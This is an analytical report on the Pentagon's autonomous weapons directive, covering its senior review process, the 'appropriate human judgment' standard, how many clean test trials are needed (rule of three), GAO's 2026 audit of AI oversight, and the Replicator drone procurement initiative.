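The Army could still build and fly prototypes without approval. Before formal development, it would apply to the under secretary for policy with evidence such as the following:

- On human judgment, it would describe how a commander decides where to send the drone, and what the planning software tells the commander about the area and the drone's likely mistakes.
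- On time and area, it would explain how the drone knows where it is when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Without a radio link it can't ask an operator for help, so it must be able to give up the attack by itself.
- On non-targets, it would identify the vehicles that the software might confuse with a gun, such as tractors or construction machinery, and limit where troops may use the drone.
- On failures, it would show what happens if the software crashes or an enemy recovers an intact drone.
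- For testing, it would present plans for trials with decoys, smoke, camouflage and jamming.
- It would also submit a plan for meeting the AI principles and the preliminary legal review.

The officials could refuse at this point if, for instance, the drone depended entirely on satellite navigation to stay inside its square, or if the Army wanted to use it in farming areas without evidence that it could tell a gun from a tractor. They could also object if the test plan covered only deserts but the Army expected to fight in forests.

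The drone's small warhead might help the Army's case, because the directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and one small drone can do less damage than a large missile. But if the Army bought 5,000 of them, they would all run the same software, and an error that made the drone attack a common type of lorry would recur wherever troops launched it. The officials would therefore have reason to consider the damage the whole stock could do.

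Before fielding the drone, the Army would return with results. Tests would have to show how often the drone found guns, how often it attacked something else, and whether it stopped when it should. Ordinary soldiers, not just the engineers who built it, would have to show that they understood its limits. Developers would have to show that they could correct it quickly, perhaps by retraining the software after the enemy began hanging netting over its guns. Lawyers would complete their review.

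The Army would probably have most trouble with monitoring. The directive requires a system for detecting when changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use a weapon could make it fail. A drone that destroys itself and has no radio link sends back no data. The Army might have to film a sample of strikes from another aircraft or fit recorders to some of the drones, which would add to the cost of a weapon meant to be cheap. If the Army had no workable plan for monitoring, the officials could refuse to approve the drone for fielding even if it had tested well. They could also refuse if soldiers in the trials kept sending the drone into places its designers had ruled out.

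Once a drone is fielded, adding supply trucks to its list of targets would probably require a new review, as would moving it from the northern European forests it was approved for to a crowded city. Doubling the size of its search square might not, unless the larger area also meant a different mission or environment, because size is not itself one of the five kinds of change.

The Army might instead try to classify the drone as semi-autonomous by sending it only against a particular formation of guns that a person had chosen. Tan gives an example of how such a plan could go wrong. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan says it is unclear whether the swarm could then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it could, the drones would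 be choosing among vehicles that no operator had selected in their new positions, and it would be hard to argue that the weapon was only semi-autonomous. To avoid senior review, a sponsor would have to make the drones abort the attack once the formation broke apart.

### What the public record shows

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This is the clearest official statement on the subject. Breaking Defense later pointed out that it could mean that no proposed weapon met the conditions for review, or that any weapon that met them had received a waiver. The statement could also be true if programme offices had wrongly treated some weapons as exempt from review.

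Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report as saying that no weapon system "is known to have gone through the senior level review process". The reason given was that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. This is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's statement because it describes only what was known. In 2022 Allen wrote that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to get a weapon through the review, but his article cites no source for this.

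Officials became less forthcoming after the directive was revised. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, an unnamed Pentagon official briefed campaign groups and was asked whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 version. He replied that the department was constantly discussing how weapons fell under the directive but could not comment on individual systems, although he could have answered without naming one. Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer.

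In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and added that the details were classified. The expert also said that the department was putting the rigour of the directive's new version into practice. These remarks are the best public sign that the review has been used, but they are ambiguous. The expert may have meant that officials were reviewing a particular weapon, or only that they had begun to set up the new procedures. In September a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. When DefenseScoop asked again whether officials had assessed any weapons, and whether declining to comment was now the policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and did not explain why.

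An earlier version of the Congressional Research Service's primer, which USNI News republished, stated that the United States "does not currently have LAWS [lethal autonomous weapon systems] in its inventory". The March 2026 version instead states that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing such weapons or has already developed them. It gives no number of reviews, approvals or refusals. The new wording does not show that the Pentagon now has these weapons, because the researchers may only have been unable to repeat the earlier claim when the department refused to discuss them.

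More recent statements are indirect. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a statement carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, this means the military was not using any AI weapon that chose its own targets. That could be true if no such weapon had passed the second approval, but also if officials had approved weapons for development, or for fielding, and troops had not yet used them. The statement does not cover weapons that select targets with traditional software.

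The directive allows the military to deploy offensive fully autonomous weapons once officials approve, so it does not by itself show that no deployment has been authorised. Writing the following month, Tan thought a natural reading of the directive was that the military did not currently authorise any. Tan also noted that there had been no reports of such deployments, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied them.

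### Whether the revision made approval easier

Many experts concluded that the 2023 revision made autonomous weapons easier to approve. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that the revision's extra pages might look daunting but gave project managers a "green light", because they could now see which criteria they had to satisfy. Scharre, who is much more favourable to military drones, said the revision supplied the mechanics that the old review had lacked. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the directive helped the United States develop autonomous weapons and did nothing to stop their spread.

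The texts support the claim that the process is clearer. A sponsor now has an office to apply to, a group to consult, a chart to follow and definitions of the points at which it needs approval. Horowitz said the ten-year deadline for updating directives prompted the release, so the revision was not necessarily meant to speed up approvals.

Critics also think the department lowered its standards. The 2012 directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new one requires measures that provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that Klare counted six times. Scharre agrees that the new requirement is softer. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is enough, and a sponsor can more easily argue that it has provided sufficient confidence than that it has ensured robustness.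 Human Rights Watch also noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout. This seems unimportant, because a Pentagon official attributed it to the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

Some of the easing came from the department widening the exemptions from review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave the example of an armed robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory. The military could give it an autonomous gun to defend itself without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks it could fight them, as long as an operator supervised and it didn't target people. Whether a robot that starts a fight is still "defending" itself is arguable. The example concerns weapons that avoid the review, so it doesn't show how hard the review is to pass.

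Others see the review as a strong deterrent. Allen argued that it was difficult to get the signatures of two under secretaries and the country's top military officer, and that the best proof of the review's rigour was that nobody had tried. He counted 11 requirements in the 2012 version. The 2023 version has 14, though several cover the same subject at different stages. The revision added requirements on geographic limits, non-targets and monitoring after fielding, and required new approval for substantially modified weapons. A programme manager who read the list and could not say how a drone would avoid farm vehicles might well drop the idea or improve it before applying.

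The absence of applications is poor evidence of rigour, though, because it has several other possible explanations. Some officers, including Pelini, wrongly thought the policy banned such weapons. Scharre says offices didn't know where to apply. In early 2023 some of the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental and so did not yet need approval, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a crewless plane meant to fly alongside fighters.

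The military may also have had little need to apply. Tan describes the Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack, so in practice the military could treat it as semi-autonomous. Developers might restrict a weapon in this way to avoid the review. But Tan gives technical reasons for keeping a person involved, such as hacking and unexpected conditions, and these would apply even without the review.

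The two accounts of the revision are compatible. Clearer criteria could help a well-prepared sponsor get approval and discourage a badly prepared one from applying. Klare and Scharre are right that the revised text makes the route to approval easier to follow, but the public evidence is not enough to determine whether more weapons have been approved as a result. The August 2023 remark hints that the department began using the process after the revision, but the revision may not be the reason, since interest in autonomous weapons was growing anyway and Hicks announced Replicator the same month.

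Figures on how many weapons were submitted, approved, refused or sent back, and how long each decision took, would help show how the review works in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defense secretary must report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could show whether approvals have become common, but they would probably miss proposals that programme offices abandoned before asking for approval. Those proposals would show whether the review deters weak ideas.

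## The standard of human judgment and the testing behind it

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's 2023 glossary doesn't define the phrase. In practice, its meaning depends on how officials interpret it and on how well the people who launch a weapon can predict what it will do, which they learn mainly from testing.

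### What counts as appropriate

US officials deliberately left the standard flexible. Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service's primer gives a similar official explanation, in which the level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. In this explanation, the standard concerns people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

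Tan adds that the answer depends on how much time people have and how the weapon might fail. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may have only seconds, so the decision that matters is probably the captain's order to switch the guns to automatic. A crew watching a parked lorry through a drone's camera may have an hour, so an official could reasonably expect a person to choose that target.

The standard applies to the weapon's design, which must allow people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Before development begins, the approving officials check that the design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Under this wording, people can exercise the required judgment during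 planning, before the weapon has been launched or has detected anything.

The strike drone in the earlier example searches a marked square for self-propelled guns for up to 20 minutes. The commander never sees the vehicle it attacks, but judges beforehand whether there are enemy guns in the square, whether anything else there looks like one, whether both answers will still hold 20 minutes later, and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. Officials could find that level of judgment appropriate. If the commander sent the same drone over a road crowded with refugees on tractors, the attack would be reckless and probably unlawful, but the design could still meet the standard because it gave the commander the chance to judge.

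Designers also make some of the decisions, such as which vehicles the software treats as targets and how certain an identification must be before it attacks. A commander who launches the drone accepts those choices. But the standard names only commanders and operators, so the designers' judgment alone can't satisfy it. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, for instance ones that show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform.

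Older weapons also rely on a decision made at launch. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, and civilians may walk into the target area while it is in the air. But the crew chose where the shell would land, whereas the drone's commander chose only an area and a type of target. The drone also takes longer, so more can change. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, by which time a commander's knowledge of the area could be badly out of date. Tight limits on time and area keep a decision made at launch reasonable.

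### Judgment and control

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want a standard of "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", stops far short of that, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), however, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the Pentagon's phrase as its term for meaningful human control. He said achieving it requires people to understand a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training.

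They disagree partly because some people read "meaningful human control" more strictly than others. Tan finds that phrase just as ambiguous as the Pentagon's. On a strict reading, a person must approve each target, or at least be able to stop each attack. The drone in the example would fail because it has no radio link. On a looser reading, a person needs to understand the weapon and limit its targets, area and time. The drone might then pass, and the two standards would be similar.

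The choice of words matters even on the looser reading. A commander can judge carefully whether to launch a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, so officials could conclude that a weapon needs no human judgment after launch, while "meaningful" implies some minimum, even if people disagree about where it lies. The flexible word allows one rule to cover both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts vehicles, but the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate.

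### What the tests must show

A commander can't judge whether to launch a weapon without knowing what it will probably do. The directive therefore requires rigorous verification and validation of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, followed by realistic testing. Verification checks that engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. Developmental tests help engineers find faults, and operational tests have ordinary troops use the weapon in warlike conditions. The requirement applies however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so it covers a cheap drone as well as a warship's missile system.

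Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will do the following:

- function as expected in realistic surroundings against adaptive adversaries, meaning enemies who respond with countermeasures such as decoys or jamming;
- keep to the intended limits of time and area, or else stop or ask an operator;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

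Adaptive adversaries are hard to reproduce in a test. Developers can test with netting if they know that the enemy hangs it over its guns, but in war the enemy sees which drones succeed and adapts. A good test would probably include a team that plays the enemy and can change its tactics between flights. The directive doesn't ask for such a team, only for countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable".

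The rule about ending an engagement covers some errors better than others. A drone can stop at its time limit because it has a clock, and at the edge of its area if it can determine its position. But if its software identifies a tractor as a gun with high confidence, nothing triggers the drone to stop or ask the operator, and it would attack the tractor without exceeding either limit. Protection against that error comes from testing how well the software tells vehicles apart and from the commander's choice of where to send the drone.

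Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Developers must check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features and look for new "operating states". The strike drone's states might be flying to the square, searching, attacking and giving up. Engineers record how a weapon can move between states in a table called a state transition matrix. If an update let the drone resume searching after giving up an attack, the matrix would change, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing could require new tests of the whole weapon.

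### How much 300 clean trials prove

The directive doesn't specify how many trials a weapon needs. Statistics can show what a given number of trials would prove.

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the weapon makes no mistakes. If the true chance of a mistake in each trial is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes the probability 5%:

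(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a mistake, the true mistake rate could be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate the weapon would make about 20 mistakes in 2,000 engagements, which is a plausible number of engagements for weapons the Pentagon wants to buy by the thousand.

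The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. If the rate were really 1%, testers would see 300 clean trials only about one time in 20.

| Trials without a mistake | Upper limit on the rate | Mistakes in 2,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Even one mistake in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 32 mistakes in 2,000 engagements.

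Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, which is expensive if each trial destroys a weapon. Testers can save money by using inert warheads or by flying the drone's sensors and software on another aircraft. They can also run thousands of trials in a simulator, but they need real flights to show that the simulator is realistic.

The trials also have to give the weapon a chance to go wrong. If the Army flew the drone 300 times over an empty desert with one gun in it, there would be no tractor for the drone to attack by mistake. A drone that nearly always gave up would also have a clean record. The Department of Defense explains in its glossary that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Testers therefore have to count how often the drone finds its targets as well as how often it attacks something else.

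Repeating a trial under the same conditions adds little. Suppose the Army flies the drone 30 times at each of 10 sites, and the result at each site depends entirely on the local terrain and vehicles. The testers have then learned about 10 sites, not 300 independent cases. Even with no mistakes, the drone could fail at up to 26% of similar sites. (The exact formula gives this figure, because 3/n is too rough for a number as small as 10.)

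The limit also holds only if combat resembles the test. The drone might make mistakes in 1% of engagements under conditions like those of the trials, but in 20% of engagements in snow, which nobody tested. If a tenth of its engagements happen in snow, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, which means 58 mistakes in 2,000 engagements instead of 20. An enemy who noticed the weakness would try to make such conditions more common.

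Software updates raise a similar problem because the 300 trials cover only one version, and a retrained version may behave differently. A short check after each update can catch obvious faults, but it can't establish a 1% limit for the new version without further evidence that the change was small.

A 1% error rate may be acceptable, since people also attack the wrong things. A fair assessment would compare the weapon with other ways of doing the same job, including a drone steered by a soldier, but the directive doesn't require testers to do this. Mistakenly attacking 20 ambulances would be far worse than wasting 20 drones on wrecks, so a commander needs to know which mistakes a weapon tends to make as well as how many.

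### Who does the testing

The services run most tests of their own weapons. Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to provide an independent check. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes and others that the department places under the office's oversight. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the director also oversees the development of realistic test standards, evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. A small, cheap drone might therefore get little independent scrutiny unless the department placed it under the office's oversight.

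In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant and went beyond what the law required. The services still run the tests, so the cut isn't evidence that any autonomous weapon was tested less well. But a smaller office has to examine fewer weapons or spend less time on each, and the cut came while the Pentagon was trying to buy more autonomous systems.

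*GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness. The article draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress.

Responsibility for testing may also move. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command created to field autonomous weapons might be tempted to pass them in testing. But the services already test weapons they want, and testers who work closely with the troops may design more realistic trials. The arrangement would depend more heavily on an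 independent office to check the results.

Project Agincourt is Hegseth's plan for setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test, but mistakes in it harm real people, and a drone that destroys itself leaves little evidence of what it hit. In competitions, the obvious thing to count is hits, so a drone that hit more targets than its rivals could win despite attacking more of the wrong vehicles, unless the judges also counted those.

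### The 2026 review of 10 AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is a rare examination of how the department checks its AI. Auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition, AI agents, surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

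The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The questions concerned the department's six tenets of "responsible AI", introduced in a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as governance and testing. They did not cover whether projects complied with Directive 3000.09.

| Subject | Answers about the 10 projects |
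|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

GAO cautioned that 10 projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the 10 were at an early stage. The three respondents who didn't know about monitoring may not have reached that point. The four who had identified no operational risks may have had safe projects or may not have looked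 hard enough.

Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal instruction. The obligation is firmer for weapons, because the directive requires their AI to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for implementing responsible AI. But 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times, so senior reviewers may have to check weapons against a plan the department hasn't finished carrying out.

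The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department-wide council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during that period that collaboration could have helped solve.

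The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer, whose duties under the directive include issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons. In August 2025 the department had the officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The under secretary is also one of the officials who approve weapons for development, so the move could bring testing guidance and weapons approval closer together, but it put another official between the officer and the secretary.

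Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes two survey responses that bear on testing. The Marine Corps noted that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. The directive requires that the technologies and data sources in these weapons be transparent to relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. If a company won't disclose its training data, testers can still measure how the weapon behaves, but they can't easily find out which conditions the data left out, and those are the conditions they most need to test.

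The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. In January, Hegseth had argued that the national security risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument for accepting some errors to gain speed is a weak reason for leaving seven posts empty, since filling them would cost very little and GAO considers responsible AI a way to help troops adopt the technology faster.

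### AI that acts while people monitor

The department's longer-term plans go beyond software that advises people. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 is unclassified, but the department hasn't published it. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, describes a doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while a person monitors, whereas in current practice a person initiates them. According to a new chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

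The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for following the law of war. The drafters warned against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They acknowledged that depending on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and wrote that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but they didn't supply any.

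When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The official also didn't define "critical operational decisions". If the phrase includes the decision to start each attack, the Pentagon couldn't adopt the systems in the chapter without breaking its assurance. If it covers only the decision to launch an operation, the Pentagon could adopt them, but the assurance would promise little more than the directive's standard of human judgment already does.

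Doctrine doesn't exempt a weapon from the directive, so an operator-supervised weapon of this kind would still need senior review unless one of the exemptions covered it.

How effective the monitoring is depends on how much time the operator has. Suppose one operator watches 30 drones, and each starts an attack every ten minutes on average. That is three attacks a minute, which leaves 20 seconds to assess each one if they arrive evenly. The operator might notice a bus in that time, but could easily miss an ambulance under a camouflage net.

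Testers could measure this in the demonstrations before the second approval by mixing wrong targets with right ones and counting how many attacks on wrong targets the operator stopped. If the drones alone made 20 mistakes in 2,000 engagements and the operator stopped half of them, 10 would remain. If the operator was so busy that they stopped only one in ten, 18 would remain, and human supervision would make little difference.

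## How Replicator bought autonomous systems in quantity

When Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, she promised attritable autonomous systems "at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The systems were meant to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

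The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains why large numbers of cheap systems might help. If the military spreads its combat power over many of them, the enemy can't cripple it by destroying a few expensive ships or aircraft. Cheap systems can also make defence costly for the enemy, which might have to fire a $1 million missile to stop a $100,000 drone. Officials also drew on the war in Ukraine, where observers estimated that Ukrainian forces were using up to 10,000 cheap systems a month.

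The plan was not only about weapons. Hicks's examples included pods of sensors, ground vehicles that deliver supplies, and satellites that keep communications working.

### Choosing the systems and finding the money

According to the Pentagon's account of her remarks, Hicks said she would use existing money, programmes and legal authorities for Replicator, and would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024. She wanted to show that senior leaders could speed up purchases by concentrating on one problem together.

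She and Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, the committee that ran the effort. Doug Beck chaired a working group that supported it. He directed the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. According to the unit, officials worked with Indo-Pacific Command to identify missions for cheap autonomous systems, then surveyed what the services already had under way and nominated candidates.

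Some of these people also had a role in the senior review. Grady, as vice chairman, had to approve non-exempt weapons, and Hicks could waive that requirement. Aditi Kumar, then Beck's principal deputy, later said that the research and engineering office took the lead on testing. That office's under secretary also takes part in the review. The overlap could have helped, because these officials would have heard about a weapon's problems early. But they would also have been reviewing weapons for an initiative whose deadline they were trying to meet.

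To pay for the first systems, the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move $300 million from other programmes in the fiscal 2023 budget, a step called reprogramming. In the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a discussion with former Replicator officials, Kumar said officials looked for programmes that would not spend all their money that year and used the surplus. Much of it came from the military services. The Pentagon also secured $200 million in the fiscal 2024 appropriations, despite Hicks's earlier remark about new money, and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025.

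Asia Times gives Replicator's initial funding as $1 billion. The three amounts add up to $1 billion, but half of that is the 2025 request.

The military services led most of the purchases, sometimes with the Defense Innovation Unit as a partner, while the regional commands worked out how they would use the systems. Kumar thought that if her unit had done everything itself, the services would not have changed their habits. The unit did lead many of the software purchases, using a streamlined kind of competition called a commercial solutions opening.

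By November 2024 officials had considered more than 500 companies and awarded contracts to more than 30, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). Three quarters of the contractors were not traditional defence suppliers.

Officials chose some products that were ready for mass production and took a risk on others that were not. Kumar put the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by AeroVironment, in the first group. American forces had already sent it to Ukraine, but Kumar recalled that the company was still making it in single-digit quantities.

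Replicator preferred systems already in development, and the directive requires its first approval before formal development begins. A weapon past that point when Hicks's group chose it should already have had that approval or a recorded exemption. Senior officials would then have had only the fielding decision left to make.

### Which of the systems choose their own targets

The Pentagon described Replicator's first phase as "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems, but it used "autonomous" more loosely than the directive does. The reconnaissance drones on the list, for example, can fly with little help but are unarmed. The official announcement of the second batch doesn't explain who selects the targets for the armed systems. The table classifies the named systems as far as public information allows.

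| System | What it is | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | An operator | Exempt, unless it has an intended autonomous mode |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition | An operator, by its maker's account | Same condition, but harder to judge |
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Reconnaissance drones for Army companies | Nobody, while unarmed | Outside the directive while unarmed |
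| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Air Force prototypes for cheap long-range strike | Not public | Depends on the version |
| DroneHunter F700 (reported) | Interceptor drone | Not public | Perhaps exempt, if supervised and defending a site |
| Dive-LD (reported) | Undersea vehicle | Nobody, while unarmed | Outside the directive while unarmed |
| Other long-range strike and maritime systems | Classified | Not public | Not known |

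The Switchblade 600 sends video to an operator, who picks out the target and can call off the attack. That makes it semi-autonomous, so the Pentagon could buy thousands of them without senior review.

The Altius-600, which the Marine Corps is trying out, is a less clear case. Its maker, Anduril, has said that an operator makes the final decision to attack, but Tan noted that the drone can also carry out a whole mission by itself. If Anduril or the Marines intended it to select targets in some circumstances, it would need review even if crews normally chose them.

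Ghost-X and the C-100 find targets for other weapons, which does not count as selecting targets under the directive. But both can carry different payloads. If the Army fitted one with a warhead, the directive would apply to it, and its classification would again depend on who chose the target.

The Enterprise Test Vehicle might or might not need senior review, depending on how it was equipped. Four companies were building versions in late 2024, and the Air Force wanted a modular design so that it could test different components. A version that flew to a building a person had chosen would be semi-autonomous, but the same airframe would need senior review if the Air Force fitted a sensor and software that searched for a type of ship.

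This account leaves out the classified systems, which may be the most important. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator's first phase until about mid-2025, said at the Brookings event that its greatest effect would be at sea and that the department still kept some parts secret. The public list shows that Replicator bought weapons that people aim, but it doesn't rule out purchases of weapons that aim themselves.

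### The software for coordinating many drones

In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit chose seven companies to provide software for autonomy and for command and control. The Pentagon said such software could coordinate "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets" and help them keep working despite jamming. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the second phase of selections would probably concentrate on software that let systems collaborate "to create lethal effects".

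Kumar said that thousands of drones would not have been much help to a commander who could not direct them. The software turned out to be harder than the hardware. According to T.S. Allen, the team spent about six months just collecting test and operational data from different parts of the department. Kumar said in August 2025 that the problem becomes much more complex at around 30 systems, and that the department was still working on it.

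The software has no warhead, but it becomes part of a weapon system when it controls armed drones. Suppose an operator marks ten enemy boats on a screen and launches 40 drones. The software sends four drones to each boat, times their attacks and, when one boat sinks, moves the remaining drones to another of the ten. A person has selected every target, so the swarm is still semi-autonomous. If the software instead sent the spare drones after an eleventh boat that nobody had marked, the swarm would be selecting a target. That would make it an autonomous weapon, although each drone might be exempt when used alone.

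To classify the drones correctly, officials would therefore have to examine them together with the software. A later software update could change the classification of several kinds of drone at once. That could trigger a senior review, but a drone programme's manager might not notice the change if another office owned the software. Kumar said it was still undecided under Replicator who in the department would own and maintain the shared software after the initiative ended.

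### What officials said about the directive

Officials did not promise that Replicator would avoid autonomous weapons, though campaigners asked them to in a letter to Hicks and the defense secretary, Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program*. Hicks's public statements were about responsibility. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said, according to The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* (2023). Her statement could be true of a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the commander who launches it is responsible for the launch.

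In February 2024 an official at the Defense Innovation Unit said her team was working closely with the Pentagon's policy office on how the directive applied to Replicator, so that weapons under consideration could be "developed, fielded and scaled with responsible speed" (DefenseScoop, 2024). She also pointed out that the policy does not require a human in the loop. Her remarks suggest that the team checked weapons against the directive while choosing them, but they do not show whether any weapon went to the senior officials for review.

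Three months earlier, Bajak had reported little dispute among experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts told the Associated Press that faster data processing and communication between machines would reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether officials were formally assessing any such weapon. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, said the department's existing AI mostly helped people understand what was happening.

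Replicator doesn't seem to have forced the decision the article anticipated, at least in public. The named loitering munitions let the Pentagon buy in quantity while operators still chose the targets. But Replicator increased the pressure for that decision by paying for software that could direct more drones than a few operators could aim one by one.

Some critics expected the Pentagon to rush, and analysts warned in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that immature software could cause catastrophic accidents. Brett Darcey of the drone company Shield AI thought it dangerous to design software for an aircraft that did not yet exist. He was talking about the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but Replicator's software also lagged behind its hardware.

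Former officials expect the rule on human judgment to remain as machines take over more of an attack. T.S. Allen predicted that within about two years cheap drones would be able to hit a tank's tracks almost every time. He thought the decision to send a drone to kill a tank would then matter more, because AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data. Under the directive, the drone's classification would still depend on whether a person chose a particular tank or let the drone attack any tank it found.

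### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

Hicks, while still in office, said that Replicator was on track to meet its goal. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Belfer Center study published in September 2025, reports that the unit that ran the initiative was still saying this in August. Public estimates of the number of systems delivered were much lower than the goal. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact figure was classified but seemed to be in the hundreds.

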